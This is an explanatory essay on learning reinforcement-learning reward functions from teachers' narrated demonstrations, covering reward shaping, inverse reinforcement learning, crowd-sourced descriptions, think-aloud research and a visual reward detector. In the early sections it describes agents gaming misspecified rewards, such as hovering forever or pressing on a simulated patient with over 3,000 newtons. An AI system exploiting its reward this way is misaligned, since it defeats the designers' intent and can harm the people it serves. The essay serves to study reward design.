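# Learning reward functions from teachers' spoken descriptions of the tasks they perform

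## What a reward function is and why a teacher's words can help specify one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. Each action earns the agent a number, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the total. The rule that assigns the numbers is the reward function, which engineers usually write by hand in code. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) instead used narrated demonstrations, which are video recordings of a person, the teacher, performing a small everyday task while saying aloud what they are doing. A learning system turned the speech and video into a reward function that a simulated robot could use to practise.

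A teacher's words can help specify a reward function because people find it hard to write down what they want as a formula, and a machine cannot determine from observation alone which parts of their behavior mattered.

### Putting a cup on a book

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a book. The state is the situation at one moment, in this case where the cup, the book and the gripper are, and whether the gripper is holding the cup. An action is one thing the arm can do next, such as moving a centimetre to the left or opening the gripper. A policy is the arm's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule.

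Researchers put these pieces together in a Markov decision process, which MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues (2014), in *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, define by four items, (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action (a wet cup may slip). R gives the reward for each such step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the arm got there. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected value of

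G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The simplest reward for this task is 1 when the cup is on the book and 0 otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues write such conditions as true-or-false functions, such as on(b1, b2), which is true when block b1 is adjacent to block b2 and above it. A reward given only at the goal is called a sparse reward. Designers often find sparse rewards easier to specify, according to *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States* (2019), but agents learn from them less well. For example, an arm that moves at random almost never puts the cup on the book, so nearly every attempt scores 0, and a near miss scores the same as sweeping the cup onto the floor.

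A dense reward gives numbers along the way, and reward shaping means adding them. Shaping is easy to get wrong. Suppose the arm receives 0.9 at every step for holding the cup just above the book, while putting it down gives 1 and ends the attempt. With γ = 0.99, hovering forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, so the agent learns to hover. A safer method gives each state s a progress score Φ(s), called the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward when the arm moves from s to s′. If Φ rises from 0 at the start to 0.9 above the book, each step of hovering now brings a penalty of 0.009, and the discounted penalties for hovering forever exactly cancel the bonus from the approach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that shaping of this form preserves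 the best policies in every Markov decision process.

### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

The cup task is easy to specify because one condition covers nearly everything the teacher wants, but driving involves many. In an example from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an engineer would have to list every behaviour that matters, from stopping at red lights to staying off the pavement, and weight each one, deciding for instance exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

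In practice, engineers design reward functions by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight teams that described their process. All eight started with a weighted sum of terms, then tuned the weights or changed the terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy.

Even a widely used reward can give high scores to behavior nobody wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports that on a benchmark where a simulated humanoid must walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the benchmark's own reward. Human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much. In a simulator of patient care, a policy for scratching an itch scored well on the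 task but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

A competent person asked to scratch the itch would not have done that, so it is attractive to learn the reward from people's behaviour instead.

### What a silent demonstration leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and called its central weakness "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with anything a teacher does.

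Better data removes some of this ambiguity but not all. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, gives the exact result for a standard model of the teacher, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Suppose a learner knows the teacher's choice probabilities perfectly in every state, and also knows how the world responds to each action. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ still predict the same behaviour whenever

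r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

for some function Φ, where E is the average over possible next states, and only then. This is the shaping term again with its sign flipped. The property that makes shaping safe for an engineer is the one that hides the true reward, the one that expresses what the teacher wants, from an observer.

Ambiguity about the reward often does no harm. According to Skalse and colleagues, it matters only if some reward that fits the data would lead to a different outcome in the intended use. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent moves to a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement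 Learning* (2024) proves that every true reward has an alternative that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment but can take any value for actions whose consequences differ in the new one.

A teacher's demonstration can be consistent with many different reward functions. For example, suppose a teacher carries a mug across a room, and the learner describes each path by two measurable features, "away from the laptop" and "near the wall", each 1 or 0. The learner scores a path by w₁ × (away from the laptop) + w₂ × (near the wall), with unknown weights w₁ and w₂. The teacher's path has the features (1, 1) and the alternative has (0, 0), so the teacher's choice is consistent with any weights for which w₁ + w₂ > 0. In a new room, the agent must choose between a path that stays clear of the laptop but crosses the open floor, (1, 0), and one that follows the wall past the laptop,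 (0, 1). The right choice depends on which weight is larger, and the demonstration doesn't show that.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | First room: teacher's path | First room: alternative | New room: clear of the laptop | New room: along the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

All four settings give identical scores in the first room, so a hundred repetitions there would not distinguish between them. In the new room their scores differ, and the last setting rewards the agent for being close to the laptop.

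Now the teacher says, "I am keeping it away from the laptop." Alone, this sentence implies only that w₁ is positive, and weights of (1, 3) satisfy that while still sending the mug past the laptop. To choose between the paths, the learner must also assume that teachers mention what drives their choices and leave out what doesn't. Then w₂ is close to zero and the first path has the higher reward. The assumption seems reasonable for someone talking through a task, but it fails for a teacher who also cares about the wall and thinks this too obvious to mention. The sentence also doesn't determine how long a detour the laptop's safety is worth.

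A second demonstration, in a room where the two features vary separately, would also solve the problem, but somebody has to notice it and arrange the room. A demonstration can also clarify a teacher's words. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use a similar laptop example in *Masked IRL* and point out that "Stay away" alone does not name the thing to avoid, but the demonstrated path can show it.

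Words can also reduce the ambiguity in Kang's theorem. Kang notes that identifying the reward more precisely requires extra structure, such as a restriction on the reward's form. "The cup is on the book" can provide that restriction, because requiring the reward to depend only on that condition rules out most choices of Φ.

### Four kinds of language

Few studies use exactly the kind of speech that Tung and colleagues recorded. Evidence about words and rewards comes from at least four kinds of language, which differ in what a learner can infer from them.

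A person narrating their own performance knows what the performance is for. Tung and colleagues' teachers name objects, describe how they relate, and explain outcomes as they work, in sentences such as "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". The timing ties each sentence to a stretch of video. From this a learner can get the goal, the objects that matter and, when the teacher volunteers them, the reasons for doing it one way and not another. (The word "narration" is not stable across the literature. In the StarCraft study it means a sequence of commands.)

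Someone describing a recorded clip sees what happened but has to guess why. A viewer of the mug video might well write "the arm carries a mug along the wall", which is true but would produce the wrong reward in the new room. Such descriptions are good evidence about which words fit which events, but weaker evidence about the purpose of those events.

A goal statement gives the end condition directly. MacGlashan and colleagues break "take the yellow chair to the red room" into a template that gives a reward of 1 when a certain object is in a certain room, plus the constraints that the object is yellow and the room is red. The sentence is grammatically an instruction, but it is useful for specifying a reward because it leaves the means to the agent. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argue that rewards learned from commands transfer to new environments better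 than policies do. In their example of two mazes and the command "go to the green star", the reward is the same in both mazes, but a policy copied from one runs into a wall in the other. A goal statement usually omits everything about the route, including any laptops along it, unless the teacher thinks to add such details.

A teacher who comments on the agent's attempt does not need to foresee its mistakes. "Too close to the laptop" is much more specific than a bare "no" because it identifies a feature and the direction in which to change it. In MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment, the trainer pressed the equivalent of "good" or "bad" after an action, or did nothing, and the agent revised its estimate of which task the original command referred to. If a trainer usually praises correct actions and seldom punishes wrong ones, the absence of praise is evidence of an error. However, comments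 cover only what the agent happens to try.

### From advice to narrated demonstrations

The earliest work in this line gave agents advice without changing the reward. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik (1996) let an observer make suggestions to the learner at any time, but the observer had to write them in a simple programming language. The system inserted these programs into the agent's estimates of how good each action was.

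In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) wanted people to be able to advise a learning agent in ordinary English. Their agents played a simulated football exercise in which three players keep the ball from two opponents, and the reward was a fixed amount for every moment they kept it. One tip was to hold the ball if no opponent stood within 8 metres. When this condition held, the system added 2.0 to the estimated value of holding, and the agent could "unlearn" a bad tip by adjusting its other estimates. Players with this tip consistently did better than those without it. The researchers ran these tests with tips already written in a formal language. Translating English was harder, and their separate program for it got only about a third of unfamiliar sentences completely right.

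In *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) presented a system that learned, from demonstrations of people's commands, to translate English into a reward function. Existing systems translated a command into a sequence of actions, which often works in only one situation. The result of the new approach carried over to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions. *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (2017) explains that the system used a statistical model built for translating between human languages, with reward templates like the one for the yellow chair as the target language. The system was limited to a fixed set of tasks because, according to the survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020), the agent began with a set of hypotheses about the possible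 tasks.

Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2017), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, linked descriptions of behaviour to states and actions, then used that link to steer what the agent tried rather than to specify its reward. A year later, Tung and colleagues combined live speech with video and replaced the coded reward with a learned reward detector, a model that judges whether a sentence is true of an image.

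Since 2023, large language models have done much of the interpreting. *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) used one to provide the reward itself. Eureka and Text2Reward (both 2024) had language models write the reward as program code and revise it after training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* covers fourteen methods of this general type and reports that the generated rewards typically far outperform human-written ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), surveys the wider field, in which language is now also used to criticise an agent's output and to retrain it.

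Getting from an English sentence to the right reward is still difficult, though parsing the sentence is no longer the obstacle it was in 2004. Tayal and colleagues warn that more detailed wording does not necessarily give better grounding, the link between words and the things they refer to. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this on simulated pandemic rules, insulin dosing and motorway driving. They asked a language model to write the reward function from an extremely detailed description of the true reward. The result was often no closer to the true reward than when they gave the model no description of the reward.

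## How teachers' descriptions are collected and matched to what they do

Researchers must collect a teacher's descriptions and match each one to the part of the recording it describes before a system can learn rewards from them. They tell the teacher what to talk about, record and transcribe the speech, cut the recording into segments, match words to video frames, and discard what they cannot use. A mistake at any of these steps can give the system a false example, such as a picture of a cup on the table labeled "the cup is on the book".

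### Recording a narrated demonstration

Tung and colleagues mounted a GoPro camera and a microphone on the teacher's head. Teachers narrated what they did and gestured deliberately to help the learner interpret their words correctly. They named objects and explained outcomes as if talking to a pupil, which is more than most people do when they talk themselves through a task.

The teachers used the present tense, which helps match their descriptions to their actions. "I am putting the can on the book" refers to what the camera shows at that moment, while "I put the can on the book" could refer to an action from ten seconds earlier.

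Google's speech recognition service transcribed the narration, and the researchers corrected its rare mistakes by hand. Some recent studies of people talking through problems use Whisper, a transcription model from OpenAI. *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) used it to divide the speech of ten chemistry students into utterances, each with a start and end time. Whisper often transcribes silence as a stock phrase such as "Thank you." In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had to find and remove these phrases from their transcripts. In a narrated demonstration, such a phrase could become the label for a real action.

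People tend to stop talking when they concentrate, which is a problem when collecting spoken descriptions. In the chemistry study, a researcher prompted any student who had been quiet for more than five seconds, which is standard practice. Wurgaft and colleagues used software that checked the sound level every 20 seconds and prompted quiet participants to speak more. Neither study involved delicate work with the hands. A teacher carrying a full cup may well go quiet during the part that needs the most care, and a prompt then could spoil the demonstration.

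Tung and colleagues cut the video wherever the spoken sentence changed. With silent video, they would have had to find the boundaries another way or film each task separately. They labeled every frame in a segment with its sentence. They left out frames that matched more than one sentence and frames in which their software could not confidently find both objects mentioned.

This method depends on teachers timing their descriptions to match their actions. Suppose a teacher puts a cup on a book, picks it up again, and only then says, "Now I am putting the cup behind the book." If the video is cut where the new sentence starts, the last frames of the first segment show the cup in mid-air instead of on the book. These frames matter most because Tung and colleagues treated the end of each segment as showing the described task completed. A teacher can avoid the error by pausing after each action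 and speaking before starting the next.

Each video lasted three to five minutes and contained 14 to 30 demonstrations, so a demonstration took between 6 and 21 seconds. The researchers recorded two hours in total, which at that rate would be about 340 to 1,200 demonstrations. To learn rewards, they used only the footage of picking things up and putting them down, which lasted about ten minutes. They describe this footage as 14 demonstration videos, presumably short clips, since 14 full recordings would last at least 42 minutes.

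Tung and colleagues argue that narrating a task takes far less human effort than captioning a video afterwards. This is plausible because the teacher has to perform the task anyway, but the researchers did not measure effort in any of their experiments. The system learned from the final arrangement of the objects, and they left much of the teachers' narration for future work.

### Descriptions written by crowd workers

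Other researchers have collected descriptions by showing clips to strangers. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) started with 20 recordings of people playing Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys. They cut these into 2,708 overlapping three-second clips. Because they spaced the clips evenly, a clip could begin in the middle of a jump and end halfway down a ladder.

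Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, then wrote a sentence for each clip. Each worker saw six clips, and three workers described each clip. The workers first watched a minute or two of footage to learn the game. They were then asked what they would tell a friend who was playing the game to make the friend play as in the clip. The form gave two model answers, one of which was "Jump once while going left."

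The researchers asked workers for an instruction, although the form labels the answer a description. Workers mostly wrote orders such as "go left" and "go down the ladder". Of the 20 sample answers in the paper, only a few mention a purpose, such as collecting coins. This wording suited the researchers, who trained a network to judge whether an agent's button presses matched a sentence, but it would be a poor way to find out what a player was trying to achieve.

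The researchers filtered the answers by reading each worker's six sentences together. They discarded all six if any was a generic remark, or if the six were so similar that the worker had probably ignored the clips. This left 6,870 of the 8,124 sentences expected from three answers for each of 2,708 clips, so about 15% were removed. The researchers did not correct spelling or check whether the remaining sentences matched their clips.

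A year later, for *PixL2R*, the same three researchers (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2020) collected descriptions of a simulated robot arm handling household objects. They made 1,300 videos, 100 for each of 13 tasks such as opening a window or turning a tap. The robot followed policies that the researchers had already trained with hand-written rewards, so no person performed the tasks.

The researchers let workers write descriptions only after they had picked the right description of a sample video from four options. Software then removed clearly bad entries using simple measures such as the number of words. The simulated objects were crude, so the researchers also showed workers photographs of the real objects these represented. This let workers recognise the toaster without reading the word "toaster", though some still wrote about a "red box".

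The project gathered 520 descriptions, an average of 40 per task. So few were enough because most descriptions mentioned only the object the robot was handling, so the researchers could pair a description of one video with any of the 100 scenes for the same task. This saves a lot of work, but it is only possible when the description doesn't depend on anything else in the scene. For example, "Move the mug without going near the laptop" would make no sense in a scene without a laptop.

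Poor entries survived in both collections:

| Entry | Collection | Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good game!" | Atari | Describes no action | Discarded with the worker's other five |
| "wait" | Atari | Gives almost no information | Kept |
| "ladder dwon and running this away" | Atari | Misspelt and hard to interpret | Kept |
| "rotate the object" | PixL2R | Does not name the object | Kept |
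| "Close the door" and "Open the door." | PixL2R | Opposite descriptions of the same task | Both kept |

The pair about the door is the most worrying for reward learning. Both sentences are clear, grammatical and about the right length, so a filter based on length would pass them. But at least one must be wrong, and a learner trained on it would reward the opposite of the task. Someone reading all the sentences for that task together would probably have noticed the contradiction.

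### Speaking during the task or describing it afterwards

Crowd workers have to guess the aim of a task, whereas a teacher narrating their own actions knows it. But crowd workers don't have to perform the task while describing it, and several of them can describe the same clip. This gives the learner different wordings for one event, which a single teacher's running commentary rarely does.

A narrator also has to do two things at once. Psychologists have studied the effects of this for decades, mainly by asking people to think aloud, which means voicing whatever is on their mind during a task. In the standard account, Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can report what they are currently attending to, because it is in short-term memory. They distinguish three levels of report:

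- At Level 1, people say aloud something that is already in words, such as the numbers in a sum.
- At Level 2, they put something non-verbal, such as a mental image, into words without adding to it.
- At Level 3, they have to select, infer or generate information that they might not otherwise have attended to.

Ericsson and Simon predicted that reports at the first two levels might slow people down but would not change how they carry out the task. In one experiment they review, 40 people thought aloud while working out which feature distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 others did the same task in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but those thinking aloud took about 50% longer.

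Much of what Tung and colleagues' teachers did belongs at Level 3. Ericsson and Simon put people's descriptions of their own movements there, because people often don't attend to which object they are moving where and have to watch themselves to find out. They also put reasons there, and add that think-aloud transcripts generally contain none when experimenters don't ask for them. A researcher who wants to know why a teacher took the long way round the laptop will therefore usually have to ask.

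Asking people to give reasons for their actions can change how they perform a task. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which discs have to be moved between pegs one at a time. Those who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version. A follow-up study found a similar improvement when people only stated their reasons silently, so the benefit seems to come from thinking of a reason rather than saying it aloud. In another follow-up, the experimenters asked for reasons only once, at the start, and this made no difference to the practice puzzle. Ericsson and Simon suspect that people under a heavy mental load stopped following the instruction.

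In *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) tested the theory on 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had no detectable effect on accuracy (the correlation was −0.03). People performed better when they described or explained their thoughts and actions than when they worked in silence. All forms of reporting tended to slow people down.

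A narrated demonstration is likely to be slower than the teacher's normal behaviour, and perhaps more carefully planned. This hardly matters for Tung and colleagues' method, because its reward depends on where the objects end up. It matters more for a system that also learns from the path or speed of the movement. Such a system might learn to reward slowness when the teacher slowed down only to find the right word.

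Describing the task afterwards avoids the interference but relies on memory. Ericsson and Simon expect reports to be most reliable when the person describes a short activity immediately, while some of it is still in short-term memory. Demonstrations of 6 to 21 seconds seem well suited to this. A teacher could perform each one in silence and describe it before starting the next, but none of the studies covered here tested this for learning rewards.

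Ericsson and Simon also describe getting people to put more of their thinking into words by having them tell an experimenter which piece to move instead of moving it themselves. However, this changes the task, and a teacher who directs a helper gives instructions but no demonstration of their own.

### Whether people know why they acted

Teachers may be wrong about the reasons they give. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When asked why they did something, people often give whatever cause seems plausible. Such an answer can be right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

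Their best-known example comes from a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint when he asked how they had got the idea, even after persistent questions. Before giving the real hint, Maier showed some people a useless one, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

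Ericsson and Simon have a reply to such cases. They say that inaccurate reports arise when researchers ask for information that people never attended to, which forces them to guess. On this view, a report of what someone is doing now deserves more trust than a theory about what caused it. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they chose the situations for their own experiments largely because they expected people to be wrong. (They were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect.)

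For reward learning, it helps to separate a person's goal from the causes of their behaviour. Maier's participants were wrong about what gave them the idea of a pendulum, but they knew they were trying to tie two cords together. Similarly, a teacher who says "I am putting the cup on the book" is stating a goal, which anyone can check against the video, but one who says "I went round the table because of the laptop" is making a claim about a cause, which is much more open to Nisbett and Wilson's objection.

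People can leave out a factor that strongly influences what they do, so a learner can't always conclude from a teacher's silence that a factor doesn't matter. The mug example relied on teachers mentioning whatever drives their choices. Nisbett and Wilson also cite experiments by Latané and Darley in which people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present. The experimenters asked about this influence in every way they could think of, but participants denied it.

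Even so, the participants' account of themselves may in this case be a better guide to the true reward than their behaviour, since few people would want a robot to ignore an injured person because there was a crowd. A learner that relies on words alone will still miss factors that a teacher cares about but has never noticed.

The way a researcher asks also matters. Ericsson and Simon point out that a yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is weaker evidence than an unprompted mention of X. Similarly, a teacher may say yes to "Were you keeping the mug away from the laptop?" even if they never thought about it.

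### Larger collections of spoken thought

Think-aloud studies used to be small because people had to transcribe and code the recordings by hand, but language models have made larger studies practical. Wurgaft and colleagues had 640 people think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each person attempted ten problems, and a language model turned each transcript into a diagram of the steps the player considered. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken 816 hours. The model took less than two hours and cost $74, but it agreed with the human coders less well than they agreed with each other.

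Many recordings were unusable, even with automatic reminders to speak. Of 6,400 attempts, the researchers removed 1,240 because the transcript contained nothing relevant to the task, and another 174 because they had already excluded at least half of the same person's attempts. After a few technical exclusions, 4,947 attempts by 541 people remained. Other projects that collect narrations remotely from the public will probably have similar losses.

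People who thought aloud solved 49% of the problems, while a group that did not have to speak solved 53%. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). Those who thought aloud also took about seven seconds longer per problem, which was significant. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking did not change how people reasoned.

The players voiced an intermediate goal, such as "Can I make 12?", in only 9% of attempts, and 58% of players never voiced one. They mostly reported the sums they were trying. Everyone already knew that the goal was 24, so they had little need to talk about goals. Still, a reward learner would learn much more from a transcript like this about the steps than about what made a step worth taking.

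The other large studies asked people to choose between gambles. Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, paired 44,038 transcripts with the choices people made. A language model with access to the transcripts predicted behaviour better than classic models of decision-making and neural networks did. It also needed only a few examples to extend its predictions to new people. Some of this accuracy could come from people announcing their choice as they make it. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports* (2026), the reasons that a language model found in people's written explanations matched their choices in 95% of trials. That figure alone does not refute Nisbett and Wilson, since a reason made up to fit a choice would also match it. The study's stronger evidence is that typical reasons for each gamble predicted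 new choices about as well as established models did.

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to reward learning. Like inverse reinforcement learning, it starts from the difficulty that many explanations fit the same choices. For each of 72 people, a language model repeatedly wrote small programs to predict which gamble the person would take. In one condition the model received only the person's earlier choices, and in the other it also received what the person had said. The researchers then scored the best program on ten choices withheld from the model.

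With the spoken reports, the programs fitted the unseen choices significantly better on average, and better for about 60% of people. For 69.4% of people, the best program with the reports belonged to a different family from the best one without them. For example, a program that directly compared the values of two gambles might be replaced by one that first combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each gamble.

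This supports the idea that words can narrow down the explanations that fit a person's behaviour. The 69.4% is harder to interpret because a language model writes somewhat different programs each time, and the researchers do not report how often two searches using only the choices would end in different families. The programs also describe how a person decides, and no agent was trained on them.

### Skills that are hard to put into words

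Choosing between gambles and making 24 are unusually easy to talk about because the materials are numbers. Many tasks that people would like robots to learn are harder to talk about. According to Ericsson and Simon, a skill becomes faster as practice makes it automatic, but its intermediate steps no longer pass through short-term memory, so the person can no longer report them. The best performers may therefore give the least detailed descriptions.

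According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts who describe a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the critical decisions. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* similarly reports that clinical experts who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions, and adds that they may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. A faulty assumption is worse for a learner than a gap, because the learner can't tell it from knowledge. Both papers cite earlier research, so their figures may not be independent.

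Structured questions recover some of what experts leave out. In cognitive task analysis, an interviewer observes experts and takes them through a task in detail. The neonatal paper reports that surgeons prompted this way described 22% more steps than they did unprompted. But if experts leave out anything like 70% of their decisions, many would still be missing from their descriptions.

Researchers have also worried that talking disrupts a practised movement. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* explains how thinking aloud could make an experienced golfer attend to each step of a stroke that normally runs without conscious control. Novices already attend to each step. An expert's narrated demonstration could then be worse than a silent one, the opposite of what happened with the Tower of Hanoi.

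Skilled people can still describe some of what they do. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, golfers thought aloud while putting, and both more and less skilled players voiced more thoughts on difficult putts. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they mentioned the mechanics of the movement. The study concludes that skill depends on more refined ways of planning and analysing a shot. A golfer can probably explain why a putt should go to the left of the hole, even if they can't say how hard to hit it.

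This suggests taking the goal from the teacher's words and learning the movement through practice or from the recording. Tung and colleagues already do this. Their teachers never had to explain how to close their fingers around a can, because the reward depended only on whether the can ended up in the right place. The approach causes problems when the teacher also cares how the movement is done. A nurse who turns a patient gently may say only, "I am turning her onto her side." A reward built from that sentence would give a robot full credit even if it turned the patient roughly.

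## From a narrated demonstration to a visual reward and a trained policy

Tung and colleagues built a reward detector that outputs 1 if a sentence is true of an image and 0 otherwise. One of their example sentences, "the coke can is on top of the book", illustrates how each part of the system works, although their experiments tested other arrangements.

### Finding the can and the book

The system first passes the sentence to the Stanford parser, which analyzes its grammar and identifies the subject, "the coke can", and the object, "the book". The system has to distinguish the two because "the book is on top of the coke can" contains the same words but describes a different goal.

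Two object detectors then locate the can and the book in the image. Both use Faster R-CNN, a neural network that draws a box around each object it recognises and labels it with a category. The network had already learned 3,000 categories from Visual Genome and COCO, two large collections of labelled photographs.

A fixed list of categories limits what a teacher can talk about. Tung and colleagues suggest matching unfamiliar words to the nearest category by comparing word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. This might connect "soda" with "can", but it would not help with a tool that resembles nothing on the list.

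The parser can also go wrong on this kind of sentence. *Modeling Relationships in Referential Expressions with Compositional Modular Networks* (Hu, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of "the apple on top of the bookshelf", which a standard parser divides into "the apple", "on" and "top of the bookshelf". No object detector has a category for the top of a bookshelf. Hu and colleagues therefore trained a network to identify the words for the subject, the object and the relationship between them. Tung and colleagues kept the parser for the two objects but used the learned method for the relationship. They do not explain how they would get from "top of the book" to "book".

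### Scoring how the objects are arranged

A third network, the relation module, takes one input from the words and one from the image, and scores how well the positions of the can and the book fit the sentence.

The language input is a list of numbers, v, that represents the relationship. A recurrent network processes the sentence forwards and backwards and gives each word a list of numbers that also reflects the words around it. The network then assigns each word a weight, and v is the weighted average of the lists. Ideally, "on top of" gets nearly all the weight, and "coke" and "book" get almost none.

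The input from the image is the position, width and height of each box, as fractions of the image's size. Suppose the can's box is centred halfway across the image and 0.35 of the way down, and is 0.08 wide and 0.20 high. The book's box is also centred halfway across but 0.52 of the way down, and is 0.30 wide and 0.14 high. The bottom of the can is then at 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 and the top of the book at 0.52 − 0.07 = 0.45, so the boxes touch, as they should if the can is standing on the book.

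In the design by Hu and colleagues, which Tung and colleagues adapted, the module transforms the box measurements into a list the same length as v. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry, rescales the result, and takes a weighted sum to get a score, S. Because of the multiplication, the same pair of boxes can score high for "on top of" and low for "behind".

Hu and colleagues tested how much a relation module contributes, using generated images of coloured shapes on a grid. Each image had several shapes of the right kind, so a model could resolve a phrase such as "the green square right of a red circle" only by using the relationship. Their full model found the right shape 99.99% of the time, compared with 46.27% without the relation module.

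The relation score does not depend on the objects' colour or texture. Hu and colleagues tried adding the objects' appearance and found that it slowed training without noticeably improving accuracy. Leaving it out also lets the module apply what it learns from a can and a book to an orange and a plate. However, flat boxes contain little information about depth. A can standing behind the book, with its lower part hidden, might produce almost the same two boxes as a can on top of the book.

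Comparing the score with a threshold turns it into a reward. The same score could be high for one relationship and low for another, so a small two-layer network uses v to predict a threshold for each relationship. If the threshold for "on top of" is 1.0, an image that scores 1.4 gets a reward of 1, and an image that scores 0.8 gets 0.

Before any narrated videos were used, the relation module learned from phrases that identify an object in a photograph, such as "the orange in the bowl". A narrator would say "the orange is in the bowl", and someone setting a goal might say "the orange should be in the bowl". Tung and colleagues report that the network represents all three phrasings similarly. This similarity lets the system learn from a description and then use a similar sentence as a goal.

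### Learning from the start and end of a demonstration

When the teacher puts the can on the book, the same sentence is paired with every frame of the demonstration, but it only becomes true near the end. Tung and colleagues use the last few frames as positive examples and the first few as negative examples, and train the relation module to score the last frames higher. Nobody has to mark the frame in which the can lands, because the labels come from the order of the frames.

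Badly timed narration can therefore spoil the start frames as well as the end frames. If the teacher doesn't speak until the can is on the book, the first frames of the new segment already show the goal, so the system would treat correct arrangements as negative examples.

For a sentence s, let X⁺ be the set of end frames and X⁻ the set of start frames. Let S(k) be the score of end frame k and S(m) the score of start frame m. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, should be

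L(s) = Σ max(0, S(m) − S(k)),

where the sum runs over every pair of one end frame k from X⁺ and one start frame m from X⁻. A pair adds nothing if the end frame scores higher. If the start frame scores higher, the pair adds the difference.

Suppose there are two end frames, with scores of 2.0 and 1.4, and two start frames, with scores of 0.5 and 1.6:

| End frame S(k) | Start frame S(m) | Correct form: max(0, S(m) − S(k)) | Printed form: max(0, S(k) − S(m)) |
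|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **0.2** | **2.8** |

With the correct form, only the last pair is in the wrong order, and training would raise the 1.4 and lower the 1.6. The printed form penalises the three pairs that are already right. Training on it would lower the end frames' scores, and the arm would be rewarded for leaving the can on the table.

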